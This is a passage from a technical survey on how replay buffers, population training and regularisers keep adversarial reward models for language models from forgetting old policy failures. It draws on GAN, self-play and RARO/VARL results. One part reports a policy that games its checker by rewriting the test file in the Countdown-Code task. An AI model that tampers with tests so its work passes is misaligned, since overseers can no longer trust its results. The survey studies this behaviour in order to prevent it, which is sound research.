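Under fictitious play, the *average* of Ge and colleagues' generators converges to 25% ones, although no single generator comes close to that share. A developer who deployed the last generator would get either all ones or all zeros. This is the most serious gap between the theory and reward training, where developers normally use the last checkpoint.

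Old negatives cause overshoot for the same reason. When half of the negatives came from a buffer that was 90% style A, the policy settled at 10% A. That is a bad policy, but it brings the share of A across all negatives to 50%.

One solution is to deploy the average policy, as AILBoost does by picking a past policy at random for each episode. For text, it might take fewer resources to fine-tune a single model on the buffer, because equally weighted stored outputs are a sample from the average policy. But the average also includes every early failure. If the policy refused half the time during the first tenth of training, refusals make up at least 5% of the buffer, even if later policies never refuse, and only further training dilutes them.

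As with the overshoot, small policy updates and a sliding window narrow the gap, so a window is better than a full history when the last checkpoint is what matters.

### Earlier policies in inverse reinforcement learning

Long before GANs existed, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) included a method that compares the expert with every earlier policy. The method starts from a random policy and alternates two steps. First, it looks for the reward that maximizes the expert's total margin over the policies found so far, counting the margin double wherever the expert does worse. Then it finds the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. Every earlier policy has the same weight in the total, much as in fictitious play.

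Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses the worst case instead of the total. If $\mu_E$ and $\mu_j$ are the average features of the expert's behaviour and of the $j$-th policy's, the reward weights $w$ solve

$$\max_{\|w\| \le 1}\; \min_{j}\; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu_j).$$

In the earlier two-feature example, the demonstration differs from a refusal by (2, 1) and from a padded answer by (−2, 1). With both failures on the list, the solution is $w = (0, 1)$, which scores the demonstration 1 above each of them. If only the padded answer is on the list, the solution is about (−0.89, 0.45), which scores the demonstration 2.24 above the padded answer but 1.34 *below* a refusal.

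When the largest possible margin falls below a chosen tolerance, Abbeel and Ng guarantee that some mixture of the policies on the list matches the expert's average features to within that tolerance. The guarantee again doesn't cover the last policy on its own. They suggest the designer could also inspect the policies and pick a good one.

### Populations in self-play

In *self-play*, a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Such a program can forget what it learned and start cycling, which DeepMind (2019) calls "chasing its tail", so developers keep old versions as opponents. Several groups have measured how much history to use.

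Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated robots to wrestle. At version $v$, they drew opponents uniformly from versions $\delta v$ to $v$, so $\delta = 1$ means only the latest version and $\delta = 0$ means the whole history. They then matched robots trained with four different values of $\delta$ against one another after equal amounts of training. Some of the games were draws.

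| Training opponents | Humanoid wins / losses | Four-legged "ant" wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only ($\delta = 1$) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Newest fifth ($\delta = 0.8$) | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Newest half ($\delta = 0.5$) | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| Whole history ($\delta = 0$) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the fewest wins for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best range of past opponents to train against differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing from it, while an untrained ant in a small arena is still a reasonable opponent. Humanoids trained against the full history of opponents lost about as often as those trained against only the latest one.

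OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the 20% protects against "strategy collapse", in which the program forgets how to beat a wide range of opponents because a narrow strategy is enough to beat its previous version. Each past opponent $i$ has a quality score $q_i$, and the program chooses it with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. New opponents join every 10 iterations with the highest existing score. When the current version beats opponent $i$, the score changes to

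$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past opponents and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $p_i$ stops an opponent's score from falling faster just because it plays more often. If the past opponent wins, its score stays the same. An opponent that the program has forgotten how to beat therefore regains priority only gradually, as the other scores fall.

#### AlphaStar

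Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players in a complex strategy game. They found that uniform fictitious play wasted many games on opponents that the agent already beat almost every time. Their alternative, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, draws opponent $B$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

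$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}.$$

The default weighting, $f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$, gives the most weight to the opponents that beat the agent most often. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation to maximising worst-case performance, whereas uniform fictitious play maximises average performance. Abbeel and Ng also use the worst case to choose their reward. The other weighting, $f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x)$, gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents and suits struggling agents.

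AlphaStar's *main agents*, the agents the developers wanted to make strong, played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against prioritised past players from the whole population. The other 15% were against past main agents that they could no longer beat and past versions of specialised opponents called main exploiters. If there were no such opponents, those games were self-play instead.

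A smaller experiment that used only main agents shows the effect of each way of choosing opponents. Pure self-play reached an Elo rating of 1519, but its lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training, was 46%. Uniform fictitious play raised that win rate to about 70% but reached a rating of only 1143. On the usual Elo scale, that 376-point gap means it would win about one game in ten against the self-play agent. Prioritised sampling brought the rating up to 1273. An even mix of self-play and prioritised sampling reached 1540 and kept the higher minimum win rate against past versions.

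These are the best measurements of forgetting in this literature, because they separate an agent's strength from its memory of past opponents. They also show that past opponents work best as a supplement to current ones. The technique is still in use. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reasons for prioritised sampling, and *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) adds the highest-rated agent from each iteration to a pool of future opponents.

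### What carries over to reward training

A game-playing program that trains against old policies has to store the policies themselves, because an opponent must react to new moves, whereas a reward model can be trained on their outputs alone. A three-billion-parameter checkpoint takes about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the same space would hold roughly three million 500-token answers.

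Prioritised sampling also applies to replayed negatives. Let $x$ be the share of comparisons in which a demonstration outscores an old checkpoint's output, and suppose $x$ is 99%, 70% and 40% for three checkpoints. With $p = 2$, $f_{\text{hard}}$ gives them 0.02%, 20% and 80% of the replayed negatives, and $f_{\text{var}}$ gives them 2%, 46% and 52%. Little of the reward model's training is then used on refusals that it already scores below the demonstrations.

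The priorities have to stay current, however. Under $f_{\text{hard}}$, a checkpoint that the reward model always rejects drops out of the batches, so the reward model can start to forget it again unnoticed. AlphaStar's training process re-estimated win rates continuously, and a reward-model developer would need to periodically rescore a sample from every checkpoint. Ranking checkpoints or clusters of similar failures, rather than single answers, reduces the risk of replaying answers that score highly because they are good.

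The shares of past opponents don't translate into values of λ. The rules of StarCraft determine who wins, so playing an old opponent takes time but doesn't distort the reward. Old negatives change the reward itself, which is a reason to use a smaller share of them than AlphaStar used of past opponents.

AlphaStar trains separate agents, called exploiters, to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole population. Adding them raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1824. A replay buffer has no counterpart to exploiters, because it holds only failures that the policy has already found. The equivalent for a reward model would be a second policy trained only to produce outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and these outputs would be added to the negatives. Exploiters also take a lot of compute. They made up nine of AlphaStar's twelve training agents, each of which used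 32 specialised chips for 44 days.

Reward training also lacks StarCraft's vast set of strategies that beat one another in cycles. Padded answers and refusals don't defeat each other, and the demonstrations don't adapt. A reward model with enough capacity can reject every old failure at once, so it probably needs far fewer stored opponents than a StarCraft agent. A buffer may therefore help less than the gains from populations in games suggest.

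### Training the policy against old reward models

Ge and colleagues also trained the generator against past discriminators, which is the other half of fictitious play. They kept a queue of old generators and a queue of old discriminators. Each new discriminator trains on fakes from all the stored generators, and each new generator trains against all the stored discriminators, with equal weights. For real images, memory limits kept each queue to five models, so the theorem about the full history does not strictly apply.

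For a language model, this would mean averaging the scores of several saved reward models. In the two-feature example, the reward model after the first update scored padding 1.50 above the demonstration, and the one after the second scored refusals only slightly below it. The average of the two scores refusals 1.27 below the demonstration and padding 0.54 below it, so each model offsets the other's error. But old reward models also bring back errors that training has since corrected. With three copies of the first model and one of the second, the average scores padding 0.48 above the demonstration.

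On CIFAR-10, Ge and colleagues report that the method raised the Inception score, a measure of image quality and variety, from 6.16 to 6.63 for a standard GAN and from 7.16 to 7.27 for one that also used class labels. The baseline scores came from another paper. Their own reproduction of the baseline scored 6.72, but they don't make clear which model it was. If it was the standard GAN, it outscored the version trained with history. Scores tended to rise as the queues grew longer, but both queues always had the same length, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of old generators from that of old discriminators.

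## Ways to keep a reward model's memory without stored outputs

A replay buffer helps a reward model retain what it learned by keeping the policy's past failures in the training data. Developers can also change the training objective instead of the data. Many of these methods come from 2018 work on image GANs, and they don't all address the same problem. Weight penalties and auxiliary tasks target forgetting. Gradient penalties damp the rotation around the equilibrium seen in the Dirac-GAN, which better memory would not fix, and they sometimes reduce forgetting too. A KL penalty mainly limits how far the policy can move.

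### Penalties on changing important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation*, or EWC, slows down changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. If $w_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ when that task ended, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2.$$

Here $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $F_i$ is the squared derivative of the earlier loss with respect to that weight.

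A discriminator has no separate tasks, so Liang and colleagues treated each block of training iterations as one. A separate penalty for every block would require storing many copies of the network. But a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic, so two running totals per weight are enough:

$$S_i \leftarrow \gamma S_i + F_i, \qquad P_i \leftarrow \gamma P_i + F_i\,w_i.$$

The penalty pulls each weight towards $P_i/S_i$ with strength $S_i$. The discount $\gamma$ is below 1, so the pull towards early, poor discriminators fades and the penalty can't grow without limit. The best EWC setting for the eight-cluster problem used blocks of 10 iterations and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, so a block's influence halved about every 690 iterations in a run of 25,000.

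The table gives averages over ten runs on that problem. Real data would get an Inception score of about 7.87.

| Discriminator | Inception score | Distance from the real data (symmetric KL) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.84 ± 2.33 | 19.6 |
| Weight decay | 5.97 ± 1.67 | 15.2 |
| Equal pull on all weights towards their past average | 7.31 ± 0.16 | 13.3 |
| EWC | 7.67 ± 0.11 | 11.9 |

EWC did best and slowed training by only 16%. But a penalty that treated all weights equally produced most of the same gain, and weight decay, which retains no information from earlier training, produced a good part of it. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from damping rather than memory.

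On CIFAR-10, EWC improved a basic convolutional GAN's FID, a distance between generated and real images, from 41.4 to 34.8. Two GANs that already had other stabilisers improved less, from 30.2 to 29.7 and from 27.2 to 25.5. Liang and colleagues also tested EWC on a text GAN that wrote image captions. The captions' overlap with reference captions in four-word sequences rose from 0.567 to 0.594, but their overlap with one another also rose, from 0.317 to 0.388, which means they became less varied.

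The earlier two-feature example shows that a weight penalty can preserve a reward model's mistakes along with what it learned correctly. After the first update, the reward model scored refusals below the demonstration, with weights of 1 on length and 0.5 on detail. Refusals differ from the demonstration by 2 in length and 1 in detail, so EWC protects the length weight four times as strongly as the detail weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that it holds the length weight at 1 and leaves the other free. Training against padded answers can then only raise the detail weight, which reaches 2.49 after three such updates. The demonstration now outscores padded answers by 0.49 and still outscores refusals, by 4.49. But the reward model also still rewards length. A padded answer that contains detail scores 2 above the demonstration, and EWC resists lowering the length weight, which would fix this.

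Later tests on reinforcement-learning agents are less encouraging. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) and *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both report that EWC reduced forgetting across a series of tasks but did not prevent it, and that tuning barely helped. In the 2026 experiments, an agent with a replay buffer kept its earlier skills as long as the buffer held enough old samples, but that agent also used a different learning algorithm. Nobody appears to have tested EWC on a language reward model in 2025 or 2026.

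### Protecting outputs or filtering updates

*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a more selective way to train a reward model for generated images. At each step, the training program compares the gradient from new preference data with the gradient from older data and removes any component of the new gradient that conflicts with the older one. In the two-feature example, the second update would produce weights of (0.35, 1.81) instead of (−0.64, 1.32). The refusal margin would stay at 2.50 and the padded margin would rise from −1.50 to 1.12, so the reward model would reject both after this one update. The method still needs old data, but only to check each update, and one stored refusal would be enough here.

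*FLoRA* instead adapts its robot reward model by adding a small low-rank update to the weights, which prevented the forgetting caused by the other adaptation methods. This approach suits a few rounds of training better than online training, where thousands of later updates could overwrite the addition itself.

A model can also generate its own examples of earlier tasks. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Training on self-generated examples of the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting. This method is hard to use with a reward model because it usually scores answers rather than writing them, and the current policy no longer produces its old failures. An old policy checkpoint could regenerate them, but it takes up much more space than the outputs themselves.

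Preventing forgetting doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, a penalty stopped the collapse and allowed longer training, but the extra training barely improved final performance.

### Gradient penalties

In the Dirac-GAN, nothing pulls the reward model's weight $w$ back to zero when the policy's answers reach the right length. A *gradient penalty* supplies that pull by charging the reward model for steep slopes. Mescheder and colleagues proposed measuring the slope only at real data, which adds

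$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_E}\big[\|\nabla_y s(x,y)\|^2\big]$$

to the loss. The slope of the linear score is just $w$, so the reward model's equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\sigma(w\theta)\,\theta - \rho w.$$

Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the two-player system are $-\frac{\rho}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{4} - \frac14}$. Their real parts are negative for any positive $\rho$, so the oscillation dies out. At $\rho = 0.1$, each turn around the equilibrium is about 47% smaller than the last, and at $\rho = 1$ the rotation disappears. Much stronger penalties slow convergence because $w$ hardly responds to the policy.

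This ends the cycle without any memory. As $w$ approaches zero, long answers, short answers and demonstrations all get the same score.

The penalty can do more for a reward model whose score can form a peak. Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that if the score peaks at the real data, it falls in every direction from there, so what the discriminator learns from one set of fakes also helps it reject the others. Their digit experiments produced such peaks throughout training. But when they penalised slopes only at real images, some very noisy images still outscored the real ones. Penalising slopes along the lines between real and fake images fixed this, and this version kept the scores of old fakes below 0.5.

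On CIFAR-10, that penalty raised the average Inception score over ten runs from 2.05 to 2.71, but with standard deviations of about 0.9. Giving real images ten times the weight in the loss worked better, scoring 3.38 ± 0.08. For a reward model, this change would multiply the optimal odds by ten, which adds $\log 10$ to every log-odds reward. GRPO subtracts the group average, so this constant would have no effect and there would be no overshoot. But the extra weight doesn't determine the score of a refusal that neither the experts nor the policy produces.

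Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence only for training that starts close to the equilibrium. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested the penalty on a dataset with 1,000 distinct types of image. Training diverged early when they penalised slopes only at real images, but became stable when they also penalised slopes at generated images. With both penalties, the generator produced all 1,000 types when trained with the pairwise loss and 693 when trained with the ordinary loss.

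Words can't change by tiny amounts, so for text a developer would have to measure slopes with respect to the vectors that represent words inside the model. It is unclear how well this would protect against old failures. A refusal differs from an expert answer by much more than a slight distortion, so a smooth peak around a demonstration may be as poor a guide to the refusal's score as it was to the scores of the very noisy images.

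### Auxiliary tasks

Chen and colleagues rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the discriminator to identify the rotation of the real ones, in addition to its usual task. The rotation task stays the same however the generator changes, so it continually trains the discriminator to keep general features of images. In their toy sequence of ten CIFAR-10 tasks, accuracy no longer fell to chance each time the task changed.

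On ImageNet, three large runs with the rotation task had an average FID of 23.6 ± 0.1, compared with 71.6 ± 66.3 without it. The gap is this large because training without the task sometimes collapsed. In smaller runs, the task improved the best FID from 56.7 to 47.6 on ImageNet but worsened it from 23.8 to 26.1 on faces, which vary less. After a million steps, a simple classifier using the discriminator's final features identified 38.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 7.4% for the standard GAN, although the better model also used different normalisation in its generator. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the discriminator still rejected old fakes.

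*Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2019) also rewards the generator for images whose rotation the discriminator can identify, and warns that the generator may then fail to converge to the real data. *Self-Supervised GANs with Label Augmentation* (2021) describes how this reward biases the generator towards images with a detectable rotation. A reward-model developer can avoid this problem by leaving the auxiliary task out of the policy's reward.

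For language, the natural auxiliary task is generating text. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues kept the reward model's original text-generating layer and trained it to produce the preferred answers, while a new layer produced scores. The table shows the accuracy of a two-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons.

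| Test set | Ordinary reward model | With text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| HHH-Alignment (helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness) | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| MT-Bench (human judgements of chat answers) | 69.1% | 73.0% |

The gains on unfamiliar data suggest that the extra task preserves useful features. *GRAM* (2025) also uses a text-generation loss to regularise a reward model. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) objects that Yang and colleagues' method still learns only from sparse labels on whole responses.

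However, a reward model can score unfamiliar answers accurately and still forget old failures. In the two-feature example, only the scoring weights changed, so an auxiliary task that protects only the features would not have helped.

### Limits on the policy's movement

A KL penalty can stop a mistaken reward from carrying the policy all the way back to an old failure. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward model has forgotten so badly that it gives refusals 1 and everything else 0. If the reference model refuses with probability $p_0$, the closed form for the best policy gives a refusal rate of

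$$\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_0\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_0}.$$

With $p_0$ at 1%, the policy refuses 6.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, so only a fairly strong penalty limits the damage. That penalty restricts good answers just as much. If experts always use a style that the reference uses 1% of the time, the policy can't use it more than 6.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$. GRPO can loosen this limit by magnifying small differences in reward.

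Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) shows that $k$ such rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same optimal policy as one round with penalty $\beta/k$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore let the policy move as far from the original reference model as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

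That result assumes a fixed reward. If the reward model changes between rounds and each round reaches its optimum, the same algebra gives

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1 + \dots + r_k}{\beta}\Big).$$

If the reference policy is updated to the latest policy each round, the policy keeps the effect of every earlier reward. With a fixed reference, its target depends only on the latest reward. Suppose the first reward model lowers the reward for refusals by 1 and a later one mistakenly raises it by 1. With the updated reference, refusals return to their original rate rather than rising above it. This memory does not rule out cycling, since Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that players who add up past rewards can still circle an equilibrium. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round would remove the memory, but it would also limit any cycle to the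 distance the policy can move in one round of training.

In summarisation tests, resetting the reference policy raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. It also helped two of the other three models. A weaker fixed penalty did not match this, so Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training within each round, which moves the policy to regions where small weight changes hardly affect its reward. They found the reward model more accurate there. They then replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the policy's gradient, which raised a three-billion-parameter model's win rate on general instructions from 52.8% to 59.2%. The reward models in these tests were frozen, so the results concern exploitation of their errors rather than forgetting.

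### Comparison with replay

| Method | Mainly acts on | Extra storage | Effect once the policy matches the experts | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | Forgetting | Old text | Overshoot, which shrinks with λ | Rejection of stored failures |
| EWC | Forgetting, with some damping | Two numbers per weight | Pull towards outdated scores | Whatever the important weights encode |
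| Gradient penalty | Rotation, and forgetting if the score can form a peak | None | None | No particular failure |
| Auxiliary task | Loss of features | Little or none | None, if kept out of the policy's reward | Features, but not their scores |
| KL penalty | The policy's movement | A reference model | Pull towards the reference | Habits of the reference model |

In their 2018 papers on discriminator forgetting, Liang and colleagues object that storing old samples can be prohibitive and that filling half of each batch with them halves the number of current ones, while Thanh-Tung and Tran argue that storage is inefficient for high-dimensional data. The storage objection mostly fails for text, because EWC's two running totals for a three-billion-parameter reward model take 12 gigabytes at two bytes per number, enough space for about six million 500-token answers. Old outputs still displace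 current ones in each batch, but at λ = 0.1 they make up only a tenth of the negatives.

Replay also makes it easier to control what the reward model remembers. A developer can read the stored failures, remove any good answers and test whether the reward model still rejects the rest. With EWC, a developer can't tell from the importance values which failures they protect. These values can also be too small for a lesson the reward model has learned well, because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. In the two-feature example, the importance of the length weight falls from 1 before the first update to 0.02 after it.

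Recent evidence from language models is consistent with the case for keeping old data, but doesn't settle it. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), the developers of a production chat system trained each successive reward model on all the preference data collected so far, and scores on older batches stayed stable or improved slightly. By contrast, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that a language model's harmlessness margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707 when it was trained with direct preference optimisation for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. The two systems differ in too many ways to compare directly, and neither used adversarial negatives.

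Weight penalties make the most sense when a developer can't keep old outputs. *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends them where privacy rules forbid storage or where a buffer would grow with every new task. A fixed-size buffer wouldn't grow, but privacy rules could still prevent replay if the policy's outputs contain information from users' prompts.

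## Replay buffers in adversarial reward training of language models

Developers have used replay buffers in adversarial training for text since at least 2020. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) trained GANs to write news summaries and reading-comprehension questions, with 60-million-parameter language models as both generator and discriminator. Before adding a buffer, they measured how well discriminators recognised summaries from an earlier checkpoint of the generator. The table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text being human-written. "Ordinary" text samples each word from the generator's own probabilities, while "greedy" text always takes the most likely word.

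| Discriminator trained on | Human text | Current, ordinary | Current, greedy | One epoch earlier, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Greedy text | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary, greedy and random text | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The discriminator trained on ordinary text was a little worse at detecting the earlier checkpoint's output (0.31 against 0.23). This isn't reward forgetting as defined earlier, because the discriminator trained on the later samples and there is no sign that it ever did better on the earlier ones. The sampling method had a much larger effect. The same discriminator rated greedy text from the current generator almost as human as real summaries, and a buffer of old outputs that all came from one sampling setting would not correct that error.

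In the last row, the discriminator trained on a broader set of negatives handled all three kinds of text, but its score for human text fell, so the gap between human and current ordinary text shrank from 0.56 to 0.45. Old outputs may reduce the gap less, since they resemble current outputs more than strings of random words do.

Scialom and colleagues then replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with text from a buffer covering the last $K$ training steps. They took the figure from research on lifelong learning, where replaying 1% of old examples had been enough to prevent forgetting. Removing the buffer lowered BLEU-4, a measure of four-word overlap with reference texts, only from 20.55 to 20.52 for question writing and from 16.86 to 16.72 for summarisation. The standard deviation across ten runs with the buffer was below 0.09. By comparison, sampling more conservatively during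 training raised the question-writing score from 18.84 to 20.23. Either 1% was too little to matter, or the discriminator wasn't forgetting anything that affected the generator.

### Training RARO without its buffer

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, draws a much larger share of the critic's pairs from past outputs. A single language model serves as both policy and critic. As critic, it reasons about a pair of answers, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The training program stores every answer the policy gives, with its question and demonstration. Half of the critic's pairs come from this store and half from the current batch. The critic judges each stored pair again instead of reusing an old judgement.

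Without the buffer, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, became unstable. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely. Eventually the critic output "tie" for every input and the policy stopped improving. Accuracy on held-out problems was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Removing the buffer lowered accuracy more than removing any one of the other four components tested. Plain supervised training on the same expert answers reached 35.7%, so adversarial training without the buffer did no better than supervised training.

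The 35.4% probably understates the damage, because Cai and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run. If a run collapsed, that checkpoint likely came from before the collapse, and the last checkpoint could have been worse.

The rewards explain why the critic ends up declaring ties. On this task, it receives 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. A tie therefore has a higher expected reward whenever the critic's chance of choosing correctly is below 55%, and a critic that the policy keeps fooling will drop below that. The policy receives 0.6 for a tie. If every answer to a question ties, GRPO subtracts the average reward of 0.6 from each one, leaving zero for all of them, so the policy learns nothing from that question.

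A critic can return many ties while training goes well. With the buffer, the critic settled at about 70% ties after 150 steps and the policy kept improving. Constant ties also have causes other than forgetting. When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict, it also ended up always answering "tie", and accuracy fell to 35.9%. In the run without the buffer, the collapse into constant ties shows that the critic could no longer distinguish the answers, but the oscillation before the collapse is better evidence of cycling.

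### What the RARO ablation leaves open

Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it. This is plausible, but they did not report whether the same kinds of answer came back, or how later critics scored earlier answers. They could have checked both easily using the stored answers.

The ablation also covers only one task and one model size. The accuracies have a margin of error of about ±1.9 points, but this comes from resampling the test problems and doesn't include variation between training runs, which matters because adversarial training is erratic. A drop of 5.9 points together with a visible collapse is unlikely to be chance alone, but a few more seeds would make the size of the effect much clearer.

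It is also uncertain whether the buffer helped because it kept old answers. Removing it narrows the critic's training data and lets the critic change faster from step to step, so the buffer might help simply by slowing the critic's changes. A run with a buffer of only the last few batches would help separate these explanations. If it trained as well as a run with the full history, long memory would not be the reason.

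RARO's shared weights may make forgetting worse, because every policy update also changes the critic. Giving the critic a separate model lowered accuracy to 39.4%, but that run kept the buffer. Nobody has tested a separate critic without the buffer, though the result would be relevant to most other methods. The history share of one half is also untested. Cai and colleagues report validation accuracies between 40.7% and 42.0% as they varied the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60, but they report no such comparison for the buffer.

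Replay also requires compute as well as storage, because the critic writes out its reasoning for every pair, and half of what it generates during training is about old answers. Still, a RARO step on DeepMath took only 32% longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker (330 seconds against 250), and the extra time includes all the critic's work on current answers.

### Oscillation despite a buffer

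RARO's training on poetry oscillated even with the buffer. The task was to write a poem from a short prompt, with a published poem as the demonstration. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the policy's reward, the critic's reward and the validation score all swung up and down, though the validation score trended upward overall. The final model still did much better than the alternatives. GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred its poem to the published one 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for supervised training.

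Cai and colleagues compare this oscillation to what happens in image GANs when a powerful discriminator overfits to temporary quirks of the generator. They also ask whether some of it reflects ambiguity in the task, since many styles of poem are equally good. Another possible cause is the replay buffer, because replay can penalise good styles of poem but not the one right answer to a mathematics problem. That would fit the steadier training on DeepMath. Running the poetry task with a replay share of 10% would test this idea.

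Damani and colleagues saw a different oscillation when they trained VARL to write stories. The checker in this task is a language model that compares the policy's story with a human one. The discriminator normally reads a short description of each story's plot, characters and style. When they let it read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The comparison changed only what the discriminator read, so both runs presumably used the buffers.

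This looks a lot like the Dirac-GAN, where better memory would not have helped. Removing the feature by using the short descriptions made training more stable and raised the checker's reward.

A third case is R-AIRL, the method in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Its critic can score a whole reasoning trace once at the end or score every token. With the same buffers and a seven-billion-parameter model, end-of-trace scoring reached 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while token-level scoring reached 38.4%. Supervised training reached 70.1%. The paper attributes the lower token-level result to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier, and a store of old traces doesn't obviously fix that.

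### Choosing which outputs to keep

RARO stores everything, whereas VARL keeps only outputs that pass the checker, since failing ones earn no reward anyway. Damani and colleagues keep the passing outputs in two places:

- **A sliding window** holds the most recent ones.
- **A reservoir** holds an approximately uniform sample of everything that has passed since training began.

The standard way to maintain a reservoir of $R$ outputs is to keep the first $R$, then accept the $n$-th output with probability $R/n$, replacing a randomly chosen output in the reservoir. At any moment, every output so far is equally likely to be in the reservoir, regardless of its age. This method does not require knowing the length of training in advance.

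Half of the discriminator's negatives come from the window and half from the reservoir. The window keeps the discriminator up to date, and the reservoir covers failures that have left the window. This split is sensible, but Damani and colleagues did not ablate the buffers. Their ablations varied the KL penalty, the features that the discriminator reads and the way the two rewards combine.

VARL also updates the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch of policy outputs falls below 0.8, so easy old negatives can't block updates by inflating that accuracy. While updates are paused, the discriminator's weights don't change, so it can't forget, but it also can't correct an old failure whose score has already drifted up. If the policy returns to that failure, accuracy on current outputs should fall and trigger updates again.

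One VARL experiment showed something close to a returning failure. In Countdown-Code, the policy has to solve an arithmetic puzzle but can cheat by rewriting the file that tests its answer. Cheating passes the flawed checker, so cheating outputs enter the buffers. The cheating rate rose around step 30, then fell quickly to near zero, and the trained policy cheated about 1% of the time. Damani and colleagues suspect that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. Reinforcement learning with the checker alone ended with cheating rates above 96%, even with a KL penalty.

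The reservoir may have helped keep cheating away, but a discriminator that never forgot would have done the same without one. It is more suggestive that the policy cheated only a tenth as often as the demonstrations, 10% of which cheated. Overshoot from old negatives would push the policy's cheating rate below that of the demonstrations, which is desirable here. But an imperfect discriminator could produce the same result, so the low rate is only a hint of overshoot.

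#### Sorting good outputs from bad

To avoid labeling good past outputs as negatives, R-AIRL compares the final answer of each policy trace with the expert's. Traces that agree join the demonstrations as positives, and the rest become negatives. R-AIRL keeps each group in its own buffer, which covers the 50 most recent batches, and updates the critic three times from these buffers for every policy update.

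In a test on GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter model, the sorting raised accuracy from 31% to 56%. The test doesn't isolate the effect of sorting old outputs, since current ones are sorted too, but it does show how much labeling good outputs as bad can hurt accuracy. The sorting needs a short final answer to compare, so it doesn't work for poems or grant abstracts, which have no such answer.

R-AIRL's buffers hold 50 batches, which cover at most an eighth of the 400-step adversarial phase, so they contain no examples of a failure that the policy stopped producing 60 steps earlier. The ablations vary reward clipping, the number of samples per prompt and the labelling, but none removes the buffers.

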